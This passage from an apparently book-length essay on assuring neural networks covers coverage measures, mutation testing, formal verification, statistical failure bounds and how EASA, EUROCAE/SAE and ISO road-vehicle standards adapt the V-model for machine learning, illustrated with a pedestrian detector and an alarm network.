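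*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) turns these numbers into a coverage measure. The tester divides the range of each of m features into k sections that are equally probable, so that each combination of sections becomes a goal:

coverage = combinations that contain at least one test ÷ kᵐ

With eight features, each divided into three sections, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. If the tester requires only pairs, there are 252 combinations to cover, and each test covers 28 of them. Dola and colleagues' input distribution coverage also uses these smaller combinations. According to *TEASMA* (2023), it counts only inputs that resemble the data the autoencoder learned from, so a tester can't raise the figure with meaningless noise, which can raise many measures of neuron activity.

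Autoencoders can also help create tests. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) uses one to check whether generated tests are valid, because a trained autoencoder gives a higher probability to inputs like its training data. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) changes the encoded version of an input and decodes the result, which gives more control than changing pixels directly. A team could use the same technique to examine a gap in its tests. If no test has both a low value for feature 3 and a high value for feature 7, the decoder can produce a picture with those values, and a person can see what kind of scene is missing.

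That person may still be unable to name the scene, since nobody controls which features the autoencoder learns. A more serious problem is that the features come from the data the team already has. If those data contain no wheelchair users, there may be no feature that describes them, and if somebody later adds pictures of wheelchair users to the tests, the measure may exclude those pictures as too unfamiliar. Input distribution coverage is therefore useful for checking how varied a test set is compared with the existing data, which is a form of verification, but it is almost useless for validation.

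### Planting mistakes in the training

Mutation testing judges a test suite by how many planted faults it detects, as Inozemtseva and Holmes did with Java programs. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, a paper about a toolkit for assessing test sets, describe two versions for neural networks. One alters a network after training. The other alters the data or the training program and then trains a new network. In both versions, a suite "kills" a mutant if it can tell the mutant from the original:

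mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants

The faulty alarm network, which raises the alarm if 0.2 × h1 + h2 − 1 > 0, reacts to a high x1 only above 6 metres but passes the tests (2, 0) and (0, 4). Here are four mutants of that network:

| Change | When the mutant raises the alarm | Killed by (2, 0) and (0, 4) | Killed after adding (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on h1 from 0.2 to 1 | Either reading is over 2 m higher | No | Yes |
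| Weight on h2 from 1 to 0.2 | Either reading is over 6 m higher | Yes | Yes |
| Last number from −1 to −0.5 | x1 is over 3.5 m or x2 over 1.5 m higher | No | Yes |
| Last number from −1 to −4 | x1 is over 21 m or x2 over 5 m higher | Yes | Yes |

The first suite scores 50%. To kill the first mutant, the tester needs readings on which the mutant and the original disagree, and they disagree only where the original is wrong. Any such test reveals the fault if the tester takes the expected output from R15. Neither neuron coverage at a threshold of zero nor sign-sign coverage required such a test.

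The example is lucky, though, because the first mutant happens to repair the fault. If the program had lowered the weight on h1 to 0.1 instead, that mutant would raise the alarm only above 11 metres. The test (8, 0) would kill it without revealing anything wrong with the original.

Nobody chooses the weights of a pedestrian detector by hand, so altering them doesn't imitate the mistakes developers make. DeepCrime, a tool that Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella published in 2021, inserts faults based on real ones before training. A team could similarly train a mutant without night pictures, with wrong labels on some pictures, or with an unsuitable learning rate.

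Suppose the team creates a mutant by leaving the night pictures out of the training data. Training involves randomness, so the team should train several copies of both the original and the mutant and compare the two groups. If ten originals correctly classify between 96.8% and 97.2% of the test pictures, and ten mutants between 96.7% and 97.1%, the tests can't reliably distinguish the groups. The likely reason is that the test set contains too few night pictures. The team can explain this result more easily than an inactive neuron because it knows what it changed.

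A surviving mutant doesn't always mean the tests are inadequate. The original network may have learned so little from the night pictures that removing them makes no difference. In other cases, the average hides failures on a rare group. A mutant that misses the only five wheelchair users among 10,000 test pictures would probably survive, and the team would correctly conclude that it needs more pictures of wheelchair users or a separate result for them.

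A score of 80% means that the tests detected 80% of these planted faults, not necessarily 80% of the network's real faults. The score also depends on which faults the team chose to plant. For example, a team that has never thought about wheelchair users won't train a mutant on data that leaves them out. Mutation testing therefore supports verification, by showing how sensitive the tests are, but not validation.

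Testing with planted faults can also take a lot of computing time. Twenty faults with ten copies each require 200 training runs, which take a little over eight days on one computer if the network trains in an hour. Most teams could not do even one additional training run for the largest language models.

### Proving that a behaviour is absent

Conditions and planted faults are of little use against unintended functions, because somebody has to think of them first. In the hand-written alarm rule, the leftover condition x1 = 999 was on nobody's list. Formal verification can expose such behaviour without anyone suspecting it, because it covers every input in a stated set. (The word "verification" has its usual meaning here, but the evidence is a proof instead of a test.)

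Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the problem as deciding whether a property of the output holds for all inputs in a given set. For R15, one such property is:

for all x1 and x2 from 0 to 1,000: if x1 − x2 > 2, then the alarm score is above 0

A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample, an input in the set for which the property is false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. In the correct alarm network, the score for these readings is x1 − x2 − 2, which is always above zero, so one line of algebra proves the property for infinitely many readings. For the faulty network, the verifier would return a counterexample such as (4, 0) without a tester having to guess it.

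A second property deals with unintended alarms:

for all x1 and x2 from 0 to 1,000: if the readings differ by at most 2, then the alarm score is at most 0

A network that had learned to sound the alarm at (999, 999) would violate this property, even if no one had considered 999. This is stronger than what MC/DC does for code, which is only to show where someone has to investigate.

Nobody can write an equally complete property for pictures of pedestrians, so researchers mostly prove local robustness. For a picture x₀ that the network classifies correctly, the property is:

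for every picture x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε, the network gives x the same class as x₀

Here ε is a small number the team chooses, such as 1/255, which is one step of brightness on the usual scale.

To prove this, a verifier can calculate the range of each neuron's output. If the faulty alarm network's readings are each within half a metre of (10, 2), the difference is between 7 and 9 metres, h1 is between 6 and 8, h2 is 0, and the score is between 0.2 and 0.6. The alarm therefore sounds for all of these readings.

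Such ranges can be wider than necessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, a and b, that each lie between −1 and 1. The sums a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2, so a verifier that treats them as independent calculates that their total lies between −4 and 4. But the total is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. When the ranges are too wide to settle the property, the verifier returns "unknown". More thorough verifiers then split the problem in two, for instance into one case where a certain ReLU is active and another where it is inactive, and keep splitting until they have an answer or run out of time. In the worst case, the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as the number of activation patterns does.

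### How large a network can be

An annual competition shows how far the verifiers have got. In the 2026 results, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The problems vary enormously in size:

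| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten properties of the turning advice, over ranges of flight conditions |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16, for larger photographs | 138 million | Same class if chosen pixels change, from a single pixel to all 150,528 |

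VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 problems, and some of them allow very few pixels to change. The transformers are a better guide to modern networks, but their designers deliberately made them small, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The largest language model in Ren and colleagues' coverage experiments has more than 90,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

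Verification of small networks has improved. Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days or never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool solved 2,575 problems a year earlier, but the totals are harder to compare because the main track then had 16 groups of problems instead of 24. The tools are also becoming easier to build and obtain. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, solved 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run the winning tool from a commercial toolbox.

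Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but many pictures still have no proof. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way that classifies 83.54% of small photographs correctly. For 66.04% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the network still gives the correct class when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. For another 6.58%, it reached no answer in 1,000 seconds. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.19% correctly, and 35.49% had proofs for changes of that size.

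Verifiers have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a tool with a last-minute bug gave 955. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network installed in a car.

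Language models pose a different problem, because their set of inputs is hard to describe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof is feasible only if the set has a compact description, such as a grammar. If the set is "all texts up to a certain length", a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten items.

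### What a proof leaves out

The faulty alarm network has a valid proof of local robustness around (10, 2), but it still misses the alarm at (4, 0). No specification covered the readings where the fault is. Similarly, ten thousand proofs around ten thousand test pictures cover only the immediate surroundings of those pictures.

The same limit applies to unintended functions in image networks. The verifier can search all possible alarm readings, but for images it can search only the inputs people specify. A proof that allows each pixel to change by 1/255 wouldn't reveal the backdoor that Usman and colleagues planted, because the white square changes a few corner pixels by much more. A property that lets those pixels take any value would reveal it, but someone would have to think of checking the corner.

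Formal verification is the strongest form of verification for the properties a team can write down, especially if the network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. Collins Aerospace contributed competition problems about networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, aiming to show that the networks have no unintended functions. Some problems require the estimate to stay within a certain range whenever the sensor readings stay within theirs. But a proof can't validate a requirement. For example, proving that a detector satisfies R13 wouldn't help wheelchair users.

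### How many trials are enough

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes statistical guarantees as an alternative when a proof is too hard to achieve. Such a guarantee puts an upper bound on how often the network fails, but doesn't show that it never fails. It also lets a team decide when to stop testing based on how reliable the network has to be, which neuron coverage can't do.

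Suppose the detector fails to report a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, and one encounter has no influence on the next. The chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a team observes no failures in n trials, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if it allows for one failure. The team must decide on the number of trials beforehand, because otherwise it could keep testing until the result looked good.

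This method can find a gap that nobody thought of. Suppose 1 in 2,000 pedestrians uses a wheelchair and the detector misses all of them. A representative sample of 30,000 encounters would include about 15 wheelchair users, so the team would almost certainly see failures. But the team would have to label these people as pedestrians instead of following R13.

The same test gives much less assurance about rarer groups. If a group makes up 1 in 100,000 pedestrians, there is a 74% chance that none of its members appear in the sample. The detector could miss every member of the group and still have an overall failure rate well below 1 in 10,000, so the bound would hold.

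The method is impractical for demonstrating very low failure rates. Suppose a requirement allows one dangerous failure in a billion hours of driving. The team would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 cars driving day and night more than 340 years. If the developers retrained the network during that time, they would have to restart the count, because the earlier hours came from a different network. Simulation can produce more hours, but the team also has to show that the simulator is realistic enough.

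The trials must also be independent. A camera that records 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but pictures of the same pedestrian a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same trial. Labeling errors can also look like detector failures. If people mislabel 1 picture in 1,000, a perfect detector would appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000, and someone would have to examine each case.

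The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a detector never fails by day but misses 1 pedestrian in 100 at night. After 30,000 successful daylight trials, the team reports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If half of encounters in real use are at night, the true rate is 1 in 200, which is 50 times the reported bound, and the daylight trials could not have revealed the difference.

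This conflicts with the list of conditions. With 500 pictures for each of the 60 combinations, the team also has 30,000 trials, and if none fails, the failure rate within each combination is below about 0.6%. But snow at a roundabout at night is far less common than a clear day on a city street, so equal numbers don't represent real driving. The team needs one sample that reflects how often conditions occur and another with enough of the rare ones.

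Statistical testing is verification if a requirement states the permitted failure rate and the conditions. It can also contribute to validation when the whole car is tested in real use and people judge whether it did what was needed. Of the methods described so far, only statistical testing can regularly show a team situations missing from its list.

### What developers say about using these measures

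Researchers have had trouble getting their test measures to the people who build neural networks. In *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) surveyed practitioners and interviewed seven senior ones because industrial teams faced testing problems that existing research hadn't solved. In *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*, You, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 developers from various fields. Kao and colleagues summarise the interviews as showing that developers find the existing measures and tools difficult to use. Each tool works differently, few fit into the software that teams already have, and some measures have no public program.

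The ADEPT toolkit is a response to these complaints. It runs several kinds of neuron coverage, both kinds of surprise coverage, input distribution coverage and both versions of mutation testing with the same type of command. It also includes decision-boundary coverage, which measures how well the tests cover the places where the network's answer changes. Some measures need slow preparation, such as training mutants or recording activations, so ADEPT saves the results for later runs. For now, it supports only networks written with Keras, one of several popular libraries, and input distribution coverage needs a pre-trained autoencoder.

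Kao and colleagues expect such measures to help teams that have many unlabelled pictures but can't afford to label them all. This use is sensible and fits the evidence that some of the measures reflect variety. But their paper describes the software and doesn't compare how well the measures find faults. ADEPT's default settings also make it easy to obtain a figure without considering whether the threshold or number of sections suits the network.

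More importantly, every measure in ADEPT works from a network and its data, without a written requirement, so a team could run them all on the pedestrian detector without defining who counts as a pedestrian. The toolkit doesn't check tests against a list of operating conditions, prove properties or calculate failure bounds from representative trials.

You et al. also emphasise that networks keep changing as users' needs change, so it matters how much work each method takes to repeat. After retraining, a team has to recalculate neuron coverage, prove the network's properties again and train new mutants. The list of conditions and the labelled pictures remain valid because they describe the road, not the network. The team can run the new network on the same pictures within hours, but the statistical bound no longer holds if developers used those pictures to improve the network. The team would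 then need to collect and label a fresh sample.

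## How aviation and road-vehicle standards have adapted the V-model

Regulators and standards committees influence what evidence counts, so manufacturers can't choose freely among these methods. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began working on this question with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing a fully autonomous autopilot. Their two joint projects ran from July 2019 to May 2021 and used two camera systems as examples, one that guides landings and one that detects other aircraft. The first project produced a W-shaped development process, which EASA (2021) describes as an adaptation of the V for machine learning.

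### One V for training and one for implementation

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) explains that software testers had already used the name "W-model" for a process in which testing starts alongside development. EASA's W-model instead joins two Vs end to end. By the end of the first V, the developers have a trained and tested network on their own computers. In the second, they move it to the hardware that will run it in service.

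*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The pedestrian detector can illustrate these steps, although EASA has no authority over cars.

| Step | Work on the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Write R13 and R14 and list the conditions of use |
| Data management | Collect and label pictures, and divide them into training, validation and test sets |
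| Learning process management | Choose the type of network, the loss and the computers for training |
| Model training | Adjust the weights and compare versions on the validation set |
| Learning process verification | Run the chosen network on the test set and study its failures |
| Model implementation | Convert the network so that it runs on the car's computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | Test the converted network on that computer and connect it to the camera |
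| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data met their requirements and that the team used them correctly |
| Requirements verification | Test the finished detector against its requirements |

Training and implementation are the two low points of the W, and the test of the trained network is the peak between them.

The W starts and ends like the V, with the team writing requirements before it builds anything and verifying them at the end. Components without machine learning go through the usual V in parallel. The W adds the work on data and training, which the team can repeat many times. If the network does badly on the test set, for instance, the team can go back and collect more pictures. EASA warns in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (March 2024) that this may invalidate the test set, in which case the team needs a new one.

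Issue 02 turns the W into numbered objectives. Before collecting data, developers have to write requirements for it, including where it may come from, how accurate the labels must be, and how complete and representative the dataset must be. Developers also have to define the conditions in which the network will work, which EASA calls the operational design domain, or ODD. The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain of the whole system, for example if the network isn't meant to work in snow.

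EASA then wants experts to review these conditions for correctness and completeness. This review is validation on the left arm of the V, and it could reveal that the conditions omit wheelchair users. EASA suggests experts in integrating the system and in developing its AI component as reviewers, but does not suggest including the people a car might encounter.

The V for implementation deals with changes made after training. To fit a network onto a small computer, engineers may store its weights with fewer digits, which can change some of its answers. EASA sends any change that affects behaviour back to the training side so that the team verifies the altered network. The team must also rerun the test set on the converted network and explain any difference in the results. Rerunning the tests is a sensible precaution, since organisers of the verification competition found counterexamples that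 worked on one computer but not on another.

EASA calls the evidence from all these steps learning assurance. Developers must show, through planned and systematic work, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must satisfy its requirements, work on data it has not seen, and tolerate disturbances.

### What replaces structural coverage

DO-178C lists structural coverage under "verification of verification results", where a team checks whether its tests were good enough. EASA has a similarly named step, "data and learning verification of verification", and wants it to support confidence that the network has no unintended behaviour, which was also one of the three purposes of code coverage.

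At this point in the W, the team checks several kinds of coverage:

- The test data have to cover the whole ODD, with the necessary completeness and representativeness.
- Every requirement for the component needs a verification method that covers it.
- The evaluation of performance needs "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters".
- The tests of stability, which add disturbances such as sensor noise, have to cover the whole ODD.

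None of EASA's objectives for training, verifying or implementing a neural network requires coverage of its neurons. This is the right choice, given the experiments on neuron coverage and how much easier it is to diagnose a gap in a list of operating conditions than a gap in neuron coverage.

Coverage of all pairs can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, as the 20-test table for the pedestrian detector did. It is also a poor substitute for MC/DC for finding unintended functions, because nobody would have listed the leftover x1 = 999 as an operating condition. EASA partly compensates by adding tests with inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial tests that don't come from the requirements. It also expects developers to be able to explain how the network produces its results. These measures may reveal unintended behaviour, but they don't provide a finite list with gaps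 that someone has to investigate.

EASA expects developers to turn the trained network into software under the existing guidance for airborne software, so the usual code coverage rules still apply to the code that performs the network's calculations.

EASA will at first accept neural networks only in components below levels A and B, because some of the methods for showing compliance at the highest levels don't exist yet. It therefore hasn't had to decide what evidence would be strong enough to replace MC/DC where a failure could be catastrophic.

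### Whether a team can show that its data are complete

To check that the data are complete, one method in Issue 02 divides the range of each operating condition into intervals, so that the combinations form a grid of boxes, and counts the data points in each box. An empty box means that the data don't cover that combination of conditions. To check that the data are representative, the team can use statistical tests to compare the distribution of, say, brightness in the pictures with the distribution in real use. EASA admits that such simple quantities may not describe images well enough, because nobody can list every possible background.

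EASA commissioned a two-year research project to test how well the available methods work. In *MLEAP*, the project's final report from May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe tests on data for collision avoidance, photographs of aircraft damage and recordings of air traffic controllers. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. Ideally a method would isolate each factor, but none could isolate even some of them. They conclude that all the methods "remain fuzzy" and need rigorous analysis by experts, but they call the results encouraging and rejected only a few methods.

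An auditor can verify a report of 100% statement coverage with little knowledge of the product, but a claim that a set of 50,000 pictures is complete depends far more on the judgement of whoever drew up the grid.

Another objective requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a network could do in service than it did in development. Issue 02 gives an example from statistical learning theory. With n training examples, the gap between the two error rates is, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

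√((d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n)

Here d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible a type of network is, meaning how many different labellings of the data it could fit. Suppose d is 1 million, roughly the number of parameters in the pedestrian network. To guarantee with 95% probability that the gap is below 5 percentage points, the team would need about 3.5 billion training pictures, but it has only 40,000.

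EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often useless for neural networks without "an unreasonable amount of training data". It suggests calculating a bound from a large test set instead, because that calculation doesn't depend on the network's size. So in practice, meeting this objective mostly means statistical testing on a representative sample, with the same need for fresh and independent data.

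### Criticism of the W and EASA's reply

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center object that the W only applies properly to supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the correct answer. Issue 02 does include some objectives for unsupervised learning, which works without labels. But EASA initially limits unsupervised learning to level D, partly because generalisation bounds are even harder to obtain than for supervised learning, and it still requires a labelled test set.

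Reinforcement learning fits the W-shaped process less well. A program learns by trying actions in an environment and receiving rewards, so what it experiences depends on what it has already learned. A team therefore has no fixed set of examples to check for completeness before training starts. Issue 02 leaves this method for later.

Christensen and colleagues also object that the W has no phase for operation. They propose a loop that feeds information from service back into the requirements and a new version of the network. The objection is fair, because the W ends when the component passes its final verification, and its diagram has no path from a problem in service to a new round of development. However, Issue 02 already requires monitoring and data recording in service, and recommends watching for changes in the environment that make a network's training data out of date.

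They report a more fundamental criticism from other researchers, who accept the general process but find that developers can verify some objectives only by experiment and others not at all. The reliance on experiment isn't much of an objection, since ordinary testing is also experimental. The unverifiable objectives are a serious problem, because an objective that nobody can meet either blocks every application or leads people to pretend they have met it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2025 preprint, raises a practical problem: learning assurance depends on defining the operating conditions, but developers get no further guidance on how to define them.

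EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on June 3, 2026 and accepted comments until August 12. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly written knowledge. These additions respond to the complaint about supervised learning. The proposal also covers systems that operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present.

A personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters. The V for training now includes managing scenarios and knowledge as well as data, which suits a program that learns by acting in a simulator. EASA concedes that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims for uncertainty that is "bounded and managed". It also provides for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data, and for a risk assessment that continues in service. These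 changes address part of the criticism about operation.

mefby also reports that EASA calls the operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability. The description is accurate if "proxy" means a partial substitute. The conditions tell a team whether a failure happened somewhere the network was supposed to work, and which pictures to collect next. They don't explain why a particular weight is there, as a trace to a requirement would.

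Both issues of the *Concept Paper* are guidance. EASA published the first text from formal rulemaking, the proposed amendment NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and EASA says it responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it includes both supervised and unsupervised learning. The guidance in Issue 03 therefore extends to kinds of AI that the proposal was not designed for. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the first one's general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

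### The joint standard that is still a draft

Manufacturers sell the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic, so they want one standard that every regulator accepts, as they have with DO-178C for software. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one for machine learning. The standard has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983.

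In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, mentions about 1,800 comments from a first ballot that had closed in April. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a public consultation, which ran until mid-September. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026.

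Like EASA's guidance, the draft uses a W and the term learning assurance. It adds a layer for machine learning between the standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware, and leaves DO-178C unchanged. SAE International and EUROCAE restrict the first edition to supervised learning that stops before the product enters service, and to aircraft components up to level C. They leave reinforcement learning to a second edition, and EUROCAE doesn't expect a preliminary analysis of what that would require until June 2027.

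Bezzecchi and colleagues report that regulators on both sides had reservations about the draft. EASA worried that the standard would come too late for its rulemaking, and wanted it to draw on experience from several real applications. EUROCAE's separate document on such applications is now due in June 2027, half a year after the standard it is meant to illustrate.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objected that the draft concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished network. It would rather have applicants write requirements for measurable properties of the network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and then show that the installed system meets them. The FAA has a point, because a team could follow every step of the W and still produce a poor detector. But measurements on the finished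 network depend on the quality of the data used, so a regulator needs evidence about the process as well. The FAA's own list of properties includes the completeness of the data.

### Approval under the existing rules

Developers of less critical systems may not need the new standard that the committee is working on. Dmitriev and colleagues argued in 2022 that a neural network can already meet every applicable objective at level D, where a failure has only minor effects.

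Dmitriev and colleagues' argument depends on treating the trained network as low-level requirements. In DO-178C, these are requirements detailed enough to program from, whereas high-level requirements state what the software must do. Under their proposal, engineers would train the network as part of system design and hand it to the software team. Programmers could then write code directly from it, because a network is a precise list of multiplications and additions. A supplement to DO-178C already allows a similar arrangement for other kinds of models.

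At level D, the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements and doesn't require structural coverage, so the team doesn't have to trace the network's weights to anything or show that tests exercised its structure. The team still has to write high-level requirements in ordinary language, test each of them under normal and abnormal conditions, and run tests on the computer that will be installed in the aircraft.

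The argument stops working at level C, mainly because the team would have to show that its tests cover the low-level requirements, which in this arrangement are the network itself, with all its weights. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible, and add that testing the network on a dataset doesn't solve this problem, though it is useful for other objectives. Code coverage is a lesser problem, because level C requires only statement coverage, which almost any input achieves.

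The case for level D is convincing as a reading of the rules, but it provides no new evidence that a network is well tested, because it relies on finding the level at which the rules don't require the missing evidence. This is reasonable for a function whose failure would be a minor nuisance, and the same rules have long applied to hand-written code.

The FAA has agreed to a method of compliance for one such network, though it asked for more than the standard documents. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the network, a small one built by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then recorded in a formal document how this evidence could satisfy its requirements.

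Collins chose this case partly because it was particularly easy. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed too much computing power. If engineers can run that algorithm on the ground, they can use it as a test oracle for as many inputs as they like, but no such algorithm exists for recognising pedestrians.

### Three standards for one pedestrian detector

Car makers use three ISO standards that cover different causes of harm, and a detector's failures could fall under any of the three.

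| Standard | Cause of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A malfunction in electronics or software | A programming error discards every tenth picture |
| ISO 21448 | A function that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation | The car brakes only for people on foot, as R13 specifies |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and weaknesses of AI components | The network misses people at dusk because the training data had too few such pictures |

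ISO 26262 follows the V-model and grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding level. (In aviation, level D is the least demanding level for software that still affects safety.) For unit testing, the 2018 edition highly recommends statement coverage at ASIL A and B, branch coverage at ASIL B to D, and MC/DC at ASIL D. These recommendations make sense for the code that decides when to brake, but not for the neural network.

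A bigger limitation is that a network can miss a pedestrian without any malfunction in the camera or the program. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. The team verifies that the car copes with known hazardous scenarios and uses validation, such as long test drives, to look for unknown ones. Before anyone questioned R13, a wheelchair user crossing the road was an unknown hazardous scenario. Once a test drive or a reviewer reveals such a scenario, the team can write a requirement and tests for it.

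ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the other two standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. Developers derive safety requirements for the trained component and give the dataset its own life cycle, from requirements and design through collection to verification, validation and maintenance. As in EASA's process, the data must meet their own written requirements. Developers then combine the results into an argument that the component is safe enough, and they keep checking that argument after the car is on the road.

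EASA keeps trained components out of the most critical functions, but the road standards do not. ISO 26262 also lets a car maker divide a demanding safety requirement between two independent components, so that each has to meet only a lower level. For example, a camera with a neural network could share the requirement with a radar that uses hand-written software. EASA's Issue 02 allows no such reduction within a component that contains machine learning.

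The car maker's approach can be good if the two components fail independently. If each misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, both will then miss the same person about once in a million encounters. But if heavy snow on the front of the car blocks both the camera and the radar, they will fail together far more often, and testing each component separately won't reveal it.
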